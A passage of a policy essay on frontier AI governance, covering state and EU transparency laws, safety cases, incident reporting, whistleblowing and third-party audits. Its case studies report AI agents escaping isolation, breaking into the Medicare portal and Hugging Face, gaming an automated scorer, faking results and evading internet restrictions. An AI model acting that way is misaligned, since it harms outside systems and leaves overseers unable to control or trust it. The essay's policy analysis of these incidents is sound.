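| Revising the framework | Yearly review; material changes published with reasons within 30 days | The same | Review at least every 12 months, with a log of changes |

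Developers must publish more in California than in Europe, but the European regulator receives far more information than the Californian one. A developer that signs the Code must give the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, a detailed justification for releasing the model, the conditions under which that justification would fail, and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. Officials can use these samples to check whether the test measured anything useful. In California, a developer may redact trade secrets and security details from its published documents, but it must describe and justify the redactions and keep the full text for five years.

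New York's law may become stricter without a new statute. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) notes that an office in the state's Department of Financial Services can make rules and consider further reporting duties, a power that California's agency lacks.

### How SB 1047 became SB 53

State senator Scott Wiener's first attempt, SB 1047, would have required much more than a plan. Developers would have had to take reasonable care to prevent critical harm, and could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of it. The bill also had audit and shutdown clauses and, according to CSIS, would have made companies that rent out computing clusters check who their customers were. European experts told CSIS that even firm supporters of AI safety in Europe would have found the bill too burdensome.

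Governor Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. He warned of the danger of overlooking small models and objected that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting. He then convened a group of experts, whose work led to the new bill, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). The group's June 2025 report emphasized transparency. SB 53 itself became less demanding as it moved through the legislature. Legislators added and then dropped an audit duty, and a California Legislature analysis records a late change that moved risk assessments of internally used models from the public documents into confidential summaries.

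Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025. One of its findings is that collective safety "will depend in part on frontier developers taking due care". The law requires developers to disclose the care they take but doesn't specify how much they must take.

New York followed the same course more quickly. The RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, banned releasing a model that would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". She had signed on the condition that the act be amended, and the amendments she signed on 27 March 2026 removed the ban, according to Cooley. CSIS concludes that the most demanding proposals fail, while those that mirror industry practice become law. This is good evidence of which rules can pass a legislature, but it is no evidence of which ones prevent accidents.

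### A plan or a level of safety

Two developers can both comply with SB 53 by keeping their own promises, even if one accepts much more risk than the other. For example, one might promise to restrict any model that gives novices modest help with a biological weapon, while the other promises to act only if a model could guide a novice through the whole process. A developer can also weaken a promise it finds inconvenient, as long as it publishes the change and a justification. Because the state can penalise a company for breaking its own framework, a cautious lawyer may well advise writing a vaguer one.

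The duty still has some force. A company may not publish a strict framework and quietly ignore it, and SB 53 separately forbids materially false statements about compliance. Employees, journalists and rival companies can compare what each developer has promised. Legislators who don't yet know what level of safety is right can learn what companies think it should be.

The EU Code comes closer to demanding a level of safety, because a signatory may develop, sell or use a model only if its risks are "acceptable". But the developer sets the criteria, and the regulator exerts influence by rejecting a poor justification.

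A law could fix the required level of safety by prescribing a *method*, such as running a particular test or encrypting the weights, or an *outcome*, such as a maximum probability of disaster. Inspectors can check a method easily, but methods go out of date, and a company can follow every step and still release something dangerous. Outcome rules leave companies free to find the cheapest precaution. They work for chimney smoke, which an inspector can measure, but badly for rare catastrophes.

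Suppose the law allowed each developer at most a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year, and ten developers each ran a 1% risk, ten times the limit. There would still be about a 37% chance (0.99^100) of a decade without a catastrophe, so a regulator that looked only at outcomes might not notice that all ten were breaking the law.

Cary Coglianese and David Lazer, in *Management-Based Regulation* (2003), describe a third option, requiring companies to analyse their own hazards and plan for them. They think it suits cases where officials can't easily measure the outcome and companies differ too much for one method to suit them all. Frontier AI fits that description, and all three of these regimes largely take this approach. But protecting a file from thieves is an old problem with known methods, so a legislator could prescribe minimum security for model weights now and leave less understood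 problems, such as assessing deception, to a plan that the regulator reviews.

### Company triggers under pressure in 2026

Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards for a model. On 24 February 2026 it replaced its policy with a version built on public safety roadmaps and risk reports. Under the new version, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. This is understandable, because a careful company that stops alone may let a careless one take the lead. OpenAI's 2025 framework similarly let the company adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards.

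The change shows that a company can withdraw its own pledge to pause before the conditions for pausing are met, and that competition is a likely reason. It doesn't show that Anthropic became less careful in practice. On 31 August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic disclosed that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks, so a company can evidently pause without the old pledge. Nobody can know whether Anthropic would have kept the pledge when a whole generation of models was at stake. The EU Code, which Anthropic signed in 2025, makes no exception to its rule on acceptable risk for a company whose rivals are ahead.

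OpenAI has acted on its trigger. Reuters reported that on 7 August 2026 the company said it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached the Critical level for hacking, and that it paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stronger controls. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company announced on 18 August that it had paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks, and it held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. It named Astra its first Critical model on 1 September and began releasing it to selected customers two days later. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests.

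A threshold written more than a year earlier coincided with substantial action. But OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face in July, so by August the company had strong reasons to tighten its controls whatever its framework required. We therefore can't tell how much of the action was due to the rule and how much to the scandal. The quick release also suggests that reaching even the highest threshold affects how a model is released more than whether it is released. OpenAI itself judged whether the safeguards were good enough.

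Two later decisions by OpenAI responded to how models tend to behave, whereas most published thresholds concern capabilities. On 20 September an agent in a training run got around restrictions on its internet access and queried an outside chatbot. OpenAI then paused other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, the Press Trust of India reported. It also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). The EU Code lets developers include behavioural tendencies in their risk tiers but doesn't require them to.

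The shelved release is the best evidence that a developer will sometimes give up revenue because of a safety result. But it is a single decision by a very rich company under intense public scrutiny. If a company chose to overlook a similar test result, we would not hear about it.

### Piper Alpha and the offshore safety case

A safety case is an argument, backed by evidence, that one system is safe enough for a particular use, whereas a framework sets out what a developer will do with any model. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965. The method's best-known test was in the North Sea oil industry.

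On 6 July 1988 the day crew of the Piper Alpha platform removed a safety valve from a pump for maintenance and covered the opening with a metal plate. That night the other pump failed. The night crew didn't know the valve was missing and started the first pump. Gas condensate leaked and exploded, and the fire then burst gas pipelines from neighbouring platforms. The disaster killed 167 people.

Lord Cullen's public inquiry reported in 1990 and made 106 recommendations. It found that the permit system, through which the night crew should have learned about the valve, was badly run, and that government inspections had been superficial. Inspectors had mostly checked platforms against detailed rules, and a platform could satisfy many of those while its crews failed to pass on vital information. Cullen wanted each operator to show that it had identified the major hazards and controlled them, and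 the Offshore Installations (Safety Case) Regulations 1992 made this a legal requirement. An operator had to describe its platform and its management system, assess the risks of fire and explosion, and satisfy the Health and Safety Executive, which had taken over as regulator. Cullen wanted most rules to set goals, but he still wanted some specific ones.

The later record is encouraging but hard to interpret. No British platform has since had a disaster on that scale. But such disasters were already rare, and systematic national records of gas and oil leaks only began in 1992, so there is no good baseline from before the reform. The US commission on the Deepwater Horizon disaster reported in 2011 that deaths per hour worked offshore from 2004 to 2009 were more than four times as high in American waters as in European ones, though many of the same companies worked in both. But the European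 figure includes Norway, which regulates differently from Britain, and most offshore deaths come from individual accidents, not the explosions that safety cases are mainly about.

Safety cases can also become mere paperwork. Between 2004 and 2007 the British regulator inspected nearly 100 offshore installations, all of which needed an accepted safety case, and found poorly maintained safety-critical equipment on some of them. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's *The Nimrod Review* (2009) found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger, largely because the people preparing it assumed that a plane with such a long service record must be safe. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), the engineer Nancy Leveson warns that people told to argue that a system is safe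 will look for evidence that it is, and recommends that they try to prove it unsafe instead.

### Safety cases for frontier AI

*Safety Cases* (Clymer et al., 2024) sets out four kinds of argument a developer might use to show that a model is safe: the model is incapable of causing a catastrophe, outside controls would stop it, it can be trusted despite its abilities, or credible AI advisers vouch for it. As models become more capable, the first argument no longer holds, and the others are much harder to support.

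A developer might claim that its model cannot help anyone attack a power grid, citing as evidence that the model failed every hacking test. To support the claim, the developer must also argue that the tests resembled real attacks, that the testers drew out the model's full ability, and that the model was not deliberately underperforming. Feakins and colleagues criticise a published example for leaving out these arguments and placing test evidence directly under the claim. I expect most errors to occur in these arguments, because anyone can read a test score but the reasons for relying on it are easy to leave unstated.

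Their main complaint is that AI safety cases start too late. In most so far, developers begin once the model is finished and infer that it is safe because their tests have found nothing wrong. The safety case for an aircraft engine rests on careful choices engineers made throughout its design, as well as on the final tests. Feakins and colleagues want AI developers to start just as early, for instance by changing the training data to limit what a model learns about weapons, and to keep revising the case until they retire the model. Otherwise, they warn, the result may be "paper safety", a document that rubber-stamps a decision already made.

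The comparison with engines is limited because engineers choose each part of an engine and know why it is there, whereas developers have to discover what a model has learned after training it. Careful choices during training help, but developers can't yet use them to argue for safety the way an engine maker can, so AI safety cases will probably rely heavily on testing for some time.

Feakins and colleagues are more persuasive about organisations. They argue that a more capable and opaque model needs a safer organisation around it, and object to earlier work's suggestion that arguments from a developer's training and safety culture matter only for less capable systems. Piper Alpha supports their view, since the night crew made its fatal mistake because information had not been passed on between shifts. An AI safety case could address such failures by showing, for example, that the staff who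 start a training run know which safeguards their colleagues have switched off.

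## How regulators learn of dangerous models and incidents

A regulator that reads a developer's safety framework still needs to know which models the developer has and what has gone wrong with them. Developers hold nearly all of that information. Officials can learn it from a register of models, incident reports, or employees who disclose what their employer does not.

### A register of models

In *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield (2026) argues that a government can't regulate what it can't see. Officials and academics can buy a car or a medical device, take it apart and use published science to predict how it will behave. Patents also oblige inventors to explain how their inventions work. But developers keep the most advanced AI models on their own servers and protect the methods behind them as trade secrets, and there is no settled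 science for predicting what a larger model will be able to do.

In July 2023 Hadfield, Tino Cuéllar and Tim O'Reilly proposed a national registry where developers would have to register their most advanced models before deploying them in the country. Each entry would give the model's training compute, amount of data and number of parameters, the sources of the data, the tests the developer had run, and what it knew about the model's abilities and risks. The model wouldn't have to pass any test, but the developer could face penalties for lying or leaving things out. The government would keep the entries confidential, much as it does tax returns. The three set the first threshold just above GPT-4, then the largest model available, because the government had no knowledge of models beyond that size, and they did not claim that models became dangerous at that point.

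Business customers would have to check that a model was registered, as employers check that a new hire may legally work, and would face penalties if they didn't. This requirement would give foreign developers a reason to register. It would also let the government halt sales quickly by suspending a registration, especially if customers' software checked the register every time it called the model.

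In the United States, President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to tell the government when they trained a model above a compute threshold and to share safety test results, but the Trump administration revoked it in January 2025. China registers algorithms and chatbots, and the EU requires developers to notify the Commission when a model crosses its compute threshold. New York will register developers from 2027, but the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) describes a programme that collects corporate information, so the state will not necessarily know what models they are training.

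A registry is a cheap way to start. Officials who read every entry might notice that one developer had found a dangerous ability that its rivals hadn't tested for. But Hadfield's version starts at deployment, so it could miss a model a company uses only internally. Suspension also does little about weights that people have already downloaded. Hadfield plays down this problem because open-weight models were then much smaller than GPT-4, but Llama 3 405B has since used more training compute than outsiders estimate for GPT-4.

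### Reporting clocks and what starts them

In California, a frontier developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. New York's RAISE Act will allow 72 hours from when the developer reasonably believes an incident has occurred. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, both states require the developer to tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. A New York developer may amend its report as it learns more, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). That makes the short deadline more reasonable, since a company may understand very little about an incident after three days.

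The EU Code's deadline for reporting an incident to the Commission's AI Office depends on the kind of harm. According to CSIS, a developer has two days to report that its model has badly disrupted critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for harm to people's health, rights or property, or to the environment. Each period starts when the developer becomes aware of its model's involvement.

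The American reports are short. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* says a New York report must give the date, a plain description, the reason the incident qualifies, and whether it involved internal use of a model. Members of the public can file reports too. According to the copy of the statute published by Counsel Stack, California's office may pass reports to the governor, the legislature, the federal government and state agencies, after considering trade secrets and security. The office must report to the legislature every year from 1 January 2027. According to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*, New York's first annual report is due a year later and will contain anonymised information and any recommended changes to the law.

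The two states define a critical safety incident in nearly the same way. Three kinds of incident require actual harm: tampering with or theft of model weights that leads to death or injury, loss of control of a model that causes death or injury, and harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about. Stealing a model's weights would therefore not qualify if the thief had not yet used them. A model deceiving its developer to escape controls or monitoring can qualify before anyone is harmed, if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and didn't happen in a test designed to provoke it.

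A wider definition can also cause problems, as the United States found with the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022. Congress wanted operators of critical infrastructure to report serious cyber incidents within 72 hours, but left a federal agency to specify which incidents and which companies. The agency's 2024 draft rule would have covered more than 300,000 organisations, and businesses objected that its definition would include minor events. In her critique of a federal law proposed by OpenAI, Fatima Faisal Khan (2026, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*) points out that the definition was still not settled in June 2026. Because the duty to report doesn't begin until the final rule takes effect, for four years a company could leave a serious intrusion unreported without breaching the act.

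OpenAI's proposal doesn't define "critical safety incident" or "dangerous model behavior", and Khan expects the same dispute over those terms. Without definitions, a company can't know when it must report, and a prosecutor can't prove that it broke the law by not reporting. She also notes that a developer can't observe incidents involving an open-weight model that other people run. A reporting duty on the developer would miss those incidents however well it was worded.

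### The Medicare portal

On 18 June 2026 (early on 19 June in Australia), an OpenAI agent researching medical spending in an internal test visited a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The agent found a way to run commands on the site's server without an account or password. It then read parts of internal program files, listed other files and created a small test file, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on emails tabled in the Australian parliament. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had opened patient records.

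After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI reviewed billions of earlier agent runs. It discovered the Medicare breach on 11 August, according to TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'*. On 10 September it emailed a public mailbox for security tips at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare. The agency's staff opened it about 36 hours later, and the prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email was sent. OpenAI said it had spent the time since August "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*.

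Suppose each clock had started on 11 August:

| Rule | What starts the clock | Deadline | Would the breach count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York, 72 hours (from 2027) | Reasonable belief that a critical safety incident occurred | 14 August | Probably not |
| EU Code, five-day tier | Awareness of the model's involvement | 16 August | Possibly |
| California, 15 days | Discovery of the incident | 26 August | Probably not |

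OpenAI sent its email 30 days after the discovery, so it would have missed all three deadlines. The company could reply that on 11 August it had only a suspicion, and that it "discovered" the incident when it finished checking. New York's wording leaves less room for that argument than California's. But 54 of the 84 days between the breach and the email had passed before OpenAI noticed anything, so even with a 72-hour rule, Australia would have waited 57 days. Earlier warnings would require a law that makes developers monitor their agents while they run.

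California's law was in force, but the breach doesn't fit its definition well. Nobody died or was injured, and nobody stole model weights. The agent got around the portal's defences, but no published evidence suggests that it deceived OpenAI. The breach fits the EU's category of a serious cybersecurity breach better, although Australia's deputy prime minister called the impact "relatively minor", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. It is also doubtful that the EU rules cover an internal agent that broke into an Australian server.

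Even a prompt report under these rules would have gone to authorities in California or the EU. California could have passed it to the US federal government, which could have told the Australian government, but SB 53 requires neither step. A developer whose model breaks into someone's computer should also have to tell the owner, through a monitored contact.

In November Australia's government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review of the case. One was to "consider" mandatory, time-bound reporting of matters including misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents caused by agents, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). The Express Tribune's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* (2026) presents mandatory reporting as settled. The recommendation's wording would cover the Medicare breach, but it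 might also cover thousands of trivial failures in testing, since models misbehave in small ways all the time. Unauthorised access to someone else's system would be a clearer trigger, and a developer could recognise it without first estimating the risk of a catastrophe.

### Employees who speak up

People at OpenAI knew about the breach 30 days before the Australian government did. An employee can alert the government sooner in such cases, but may lose their job or career for doing so.

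SB 53 protects employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents when they report concerns to California's attorney general, a federal authority, or someone in the company with the power to investigate. They need reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the act or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. An employee who suffers retaliation can sue. A large developer must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to each person who reports through it. The attorney general can pass employees' reports to other parts of government.

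These protections leave out many people. An engineer who works on products may see a dangerous shortcut but not be covered, because the job doesn't involve managing catastrophic risk. Someone who wanted to tell the Australian government about the Medicare portal would have struggled to rely on SB 53, because the breach was not catastrophic and the act's list of recipients doesn't include foreign governments. Other laws protect employees who report crimes, but conduct can be dangerous without being a crime. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* says the agent broke no current Australian law.

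New York's legislators removed whistleblower protection from the RAISE Act, which CSIS calls a missed opportunity because such protection is cheap and effective. In Europe, a general whistleblowing directive that is already quite strict covers AI workers. Khan considers whistleblower protection one of the easiest parts of a federal law to write, since American financial law offers tested templates. The definition of "severe risk" matters here too, because an employee who must guess whether a concern qualifies may well keep quiet.

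### Near misses in aviation

On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood an approach clearance and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots, but TWA's pilots never received the warning.

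The Federal Aviation Administration set up a reporting programme in 1975. It soon concluded that pilots would speak more freely to an organisation that couldn't punish them, so it asked the space agency NASA to run the programme. The Aviation Safety Reporting System opened in April 1976.

A pilot, controller or mechanic sends NASA an account of what went wrong. At least two analysts read it, and they may call the reporter for details. They then remove the names, return the identifying strip to the reporter as proof of filing, and alert the FAA or others if the hazard is urgent. The FAA can't use the report to punish the reporter. It can still record a violation it learns of in some other way, but it waives the fine or licence suspension if the mistake was inadvertent, the person reported it within ten days, and the person had no violation in the previous five years. These protections don't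 cover accidents or crimes, and a separate rule makes accident reports compulsory.

NASA received about 28,000 reports in the first five years. It later received around 100,000 a year, and the total now exceeds two million. In 1981 the NASA researchers Charles Billings and Edward Cheaney found that more than 70% of the early reports involved a failure to pass information properly between people. Their work contributed to research on how crews communicate. Individual alerts have also led airports to change confusing markings and publishers to correct charts.

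The record is good evidence that people will admit mistakes under these terms and that their reports lead to repairs, but the system's effect on accidents is much harder to measure. After the 1974 crash the FAA also required airliners to carry ground-warning devices and clarified approach procedures, so any later drop in crashes may not be due to reporting alone. And because reporting is voluntary, a rise in reports may mean more danger or just more willingness to report.

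The easiest feature of earlier reporting systems to carry over to frontier AI would be an operator independent of the enforcer. In California, one office already receives incident reports and the attorney general sues for penalties, and New York will divide the work the same way from 2027. A technical body with no power to fine could collect reports of near misses from all the developers.

Limited immunity needs more adaptation, because an AI company has more to fear from a report than any one employee does. Australia is expected to give companies that report promptly some protection from penalties, according to HeadTopics. As in aviation, that protection should cover inadvertent breaches but not deliberate ones. Victims should still be able to claim damages, or companies could avoid paying for harm by reporting it quickly.

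Removing names from reports would often fail to hide who sent them. There are hundreds of thousands of pilots but only a handful of frontier developers, so a useful account of an incident will often reveal which developer was involved, and perhaps ten people there knew about it. Because officials will usually be able to guess who sent a report, the law would have to restrict what they may do with it. With so few reports, officials would also learn more from investigating each one than from counting them.

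Competition is another obstacle to reporting. An AI developer may fear that a detailed report will reveal a valuable training method or give a rival a story for the press. In aviation, pilots share the danger with their passengers, and airlines use the same airports and aircraft, so a warning from one helps the rest. But AI developers also build similar agents and give them similar tools. If one company's agents start breaking into outside systems, its competitors have reason to want a warning, just as TWA's pilots did in 1974.

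## Outside audits and who can be trusted to do them

Incident reports and whistleblowing depend on somebody inside the company noticing a problem and deciding to report it. In a third-party audit, outsiders examine a developer's systems or practices and report what they find. Auditors have checked company accounts for more than a century, but audits of frontier AI have so far been only partial. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) describe what a full audit would involve in *Frontier AI Auditing*. Several of them work for organisations that evaluate AI models, so they know the work first-hand but may also gain if audits become compulsory.

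### One audit from start to finish

Suppose a developer has promised in its safety framework not to release a model capable of serious cyberattacks unless the model's safeguards block requests for help with them. The developer now wants an auditor to confirm that it kept this promise for a new model.

The developer and the auditor first agree on the scope of the audit and the standard the auditor will apply. An accountant can check a company's books against detailed accounting rules, but Brundage and colleagues warn that existing regulations contain few substantive standards for an AI auditor to use. The auditor can therefore establish whether the developer kept its commitments, but not whether those commitments were strict enough. A clean report on weak commitments could even do harm if readers take it to mean that the model is safe.

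An auditor with access only to the public product learns little more than a diligent customer would. The auditor needs a version of the model without safeguards to find out what it could do if they failed, and internal documents to judge the release decision. Developers reasonably worry about leaks, so the auditor might work on the company's premises or on a monitored laptop. The auditor also needs to keep the test questions secret, because a developer that saw them could train its model to pass.

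The auditor then writes down which tests to run and what result would count as a failure, before seeing any scores. The auditor sets the model new hacking tasks, tries to break the safeguards, and repeats some of the developer's own tests to check that the developer didn't report only the flattering results. Interviews cover what documents leave out, such as whether anyone objected to the release and whether managers followed their own checklist.

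An auditor can assess a model correctly and still misjudge the risks the company poses. The public model may have excellent safeguards while engineers use a more capable one internally with few restrictions. The developer may connect the audited model to a new tool a week after the audit, or protect its public service well but leave the weights poorly guarded. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to examine the whole company, including its computing hardware and how it makes decisions.

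The developer sees a draft and may correct factual errors, but the auditor decides the conclusions and records any objections. If the developer refused access without a good reason, the auditor should count that against it. The board, senior executives and sometimes a regulator receive the full report. The public gets a summary, which the auditor confirms is fair. The conclusions lapse when the system changes enough to undermine them.

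An unfavorable audit report doesn't by itself stop a release. The company may fix the problem, customers may go elsewhere, or a regulator may step in, but the auditor can't make any of them act.

### Levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much a reader can rely on an audit's conclusions. They stress that their cost estimates are very uncertain.

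| Level | Time and access | What the auditor could still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; can query several versions of one system and read some internal documents | Abilities that take skill to draw out; gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; partial access to the workings of key systems, detailed safety records, interviews across the company | Problems in areas not sampled; hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
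| AAL-3, high | Several years; full access to all models and authority to examine anything | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself; compromised hardware | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident records, hardware checks and surprise inspections | Evasion methods that nobody has yet thought of | Several million dollars a year |

They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026 they expected AAL-2 to become practical by the middle of the year, and AAL-3 perhaps in early 2027 if investment began soon. They considered AAL-4 infeasible at the time, but thought governments might eventually need it to verify an agreement between the United States and China.

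Even the most expensive audit costs little compared with the billions a leading developer spends. Skilled people are scarcer than money. Specialised non-profits and government institutes probably employed only a few hundred people on this work in late 2025.

Audits at the levels possible today are also better at catching carelessness than fraud. At AAL-1, auditors take the company's statements largely at face value, and at AAL-2 they still assume the company isn't actively deceiving them. But the public has particular reason to worry about a company willing to deceive its auditor.

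Even with honest cooperation, audits would have limits. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how people might lose control of AI, said in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that test results are hard to apply outside the settings that produced them. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluation at Stanford, said that results become less accurate as testers move from single models to groups of interacting agents. For now, auditors can probably judge whether a company followed its own procedures more confidently than they can predict how its model will behave next year.

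### When the company pays its auditor

Most auditors in other industries work for the company they examine, which can drop them if it dislikes the result. Suppose that reporting a serious problem raises an auditor's chance of losing the client by *d*, and that future work for the client is worth *V*. If the auditor hides the problem instead, there is a chance *q* that someone exposes the false report, which would cost the auditor *P* in fines and lost business. Honesty pays only if

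*q* × *P* > *d* × *V*

If *V* is $5 million and *d* is 40%, an honest report costs the auditor an expected $2 million in future work. If *q* is 5% and *P* is $20 million, a false report costs an expected $1 million. An auditor with strong principles will still tell the truth, but a company that chooses its own auditor may not hire that auditor again.

Consulting work increases *V*. In 2000, the year before the energy company Enron collapsed, its auditor Arthur Andersen earned $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other services. Having few possible clients also increases the pressure. Some professions treat a client that provides 10% or 15% of an auditor's fees as a threat to independence. An auditor that worked only for eight frontier developers, all paying equal fees, would get 12.5% of its fees from each.

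Brundage and colleagues list other possible payers, including insurers, a fund run by a regulator, and a levy on the whole industry. They don't recommend one, because there is little evidence on how well the alternatives work. The best evidence comes from factories in India.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996 the state of Gujarat has required factories with a high potential to pollute to hire a private auditor each year. The auditor visits the plant, measures its emissions and reports to the state regulator. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement and published the results in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

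Their two-year experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They chose about half at random to join the new system, while the others kept picking and paying their own auditors. Under the new system, the researchers randomly assigned each plant an auditor and paid the auditor a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent engineers then repeated the measurements at some of the plants. In the second year, the researchers also paid auditors more for accurate readings.

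Repeat measurements at plants under the old system revealed widespread false reporting. Auditors reported that 7% of readings for particulates, a major air pollutant, broke the legal limit, when the true share was 59%. Many reported values fell just below the limit. Across all the pollutants studied, about 29% of readings falsely showed that a plant complied. The new system cut such false reports by about 80%. Some auditors worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement didn't come only from replacing bad auditors with good ones.

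Plants under the new system also cut their emissions by about 0.21 standard deviations relative to the other plants, mostly because the worst polluters cut back. Those plants faced the greatest risk from an accurate report, since the regulator tended to save its harshest penalties, such as closure, for extreme violations.

Because the researchers randomised which plants joined, the new system almost certainly caused these changes. But it combined random assignment, central payment, re-checks and accuracy bonuses, and the experiment can't fully separate their effects. In the terms used above, the first two reduce *d*, and re-checks raise *q*. The fixed fee was also higher than most plants had been paying, so auditors could better afford to do the work properly.

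The experiment shows that an audit market can fail badly when companies choose and pay their auditors, and that changing the incentives can fix much of the problem. It doesn't measure how often AI evaluators slant their findings. Fees in Gujarat were often too low to cover the cost of an honest audit, while many of the best-known AI evaluators are non-profits with money from donors.

The result on emissions is harder to transfer to AI. A second engineer can measure emissions from the same chimney and compare the reading with a legal limit. AI has few agreed limits, and two competent testers may get different results from the same model because one of them prompts it better. The Gujarat regulator could also close a plant. An AI developer would be less likely to change if a truthful audit had no consequences.

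The re-checks would be the easiest part to copy. A government could choose some audits at random, give a second team the same access, and publish any serious disagreement. Assigning auditors at random is harder when so few are qualified, but a regulator could still draw lots among those with the right skills and no business ties to the developer.

### Mandatory audits in law

American legislators have repeatedly proposed compulsory audits and then removed them. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have required one every year from 2026. CSIS records that legislators added an outside-audit requirement to SB 53 in July 2025 and removed it before the final vote. New York's RAISE Act also contained one at first, but it met fierce opposition and was removed before the governor signed the bill. On outside assessment, SB 53 and the RAISE Act now require only that developers disclose their use of outside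 assessors. In California, a developer that lies about this risks a civil penalty of up to $1 million. In New York, the maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

Illinois kept the requirement that frontier developers undergo third-party evaluation, and its SB 315 also places duties on the evaluators. CSIS describes the bill as recently approved in a comparison running to June 2026. Michigan's HB 4668 would do the same as the Illinois bill, but it is far from final approval. Because the leading developers sell the same models throughout the country, an audit done for Illinois could benefit people in other states if the public learns enough about the result.

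An audit law also has to define who counts as an auditor. California's AB 1405 of 2026 sets up a state register of auditors. Under the version its sponsors put forward in 2025, auditors would have had to enrol before carrying out an AI audit required by state law, and the public could have reported misconduct by registered auditors. That would help people check an auditor's record. But SB 53 doesn't require frontier developers to be audited, so a register limited to compulsory audits would do little for frontier AI until California made such audits compulsory for its developers.

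The EU's AI Act lets developers evaluate their own models. Its voluntary Code of Practice calls for independent outside evaluation, but makes exceptions for a model similar to one already shown to be safe and for a developer that can't find qualified evaluators. The second exception is sensible while evaluators are scarce, but it gives a reluctant developer an excuse not to search thoroughly.

### Six days inside OpenAI

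Two METR employees and Redwood's chief scientist worked inside OpenAI to investigate the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI's agents had been working on a set of hacking tasks called ExploitGym. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the investigators' findings and the terms on which they worked.

About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another found a way to communicate, and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Many had tasks that were impossible to solve in the required way, so they looked for ways to fool the automated scorer. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, mainly to look for clues about how the scorer worked. Their written reasoning showed that they recognised the attack was out of bounds. At least 7% of the records that the investigators examined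 contained actions or results that agents had faked, though all the fakes they found were small tests.

The investigators had good access in some respects. OpenAI gave them 1.2 million entries from the agents' message board and about 1,300 records of agents at work, including their raw reasoning. They also spoke in depth with nine OpenAI researchers. They took no payment, but OpenAI gave them free use of its models, which was worth roughly $400,000 by their estimate.

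OpenAI still set the limits of the investigation, which covered seven agreed questions, including one OpenAI had added. It excluded how the behaviour arose in training, whether it belonged to a wider pattern, how well the safeguards had worked, and whether the company's planned fixes would succeed. The investigators couldn't run the internal model behind most of the attack, and OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't use it either. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report, though the investigators could tell readers whether it had removed anything important. They noted one such removal, of information about how the internal model was trained and used.

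These terms fall short of what METR thinks such an investigation needs. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants outside experts to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data. Without that access, outsiders can describe in detail what the agents did but can say much less about why training produced a model that would do it.

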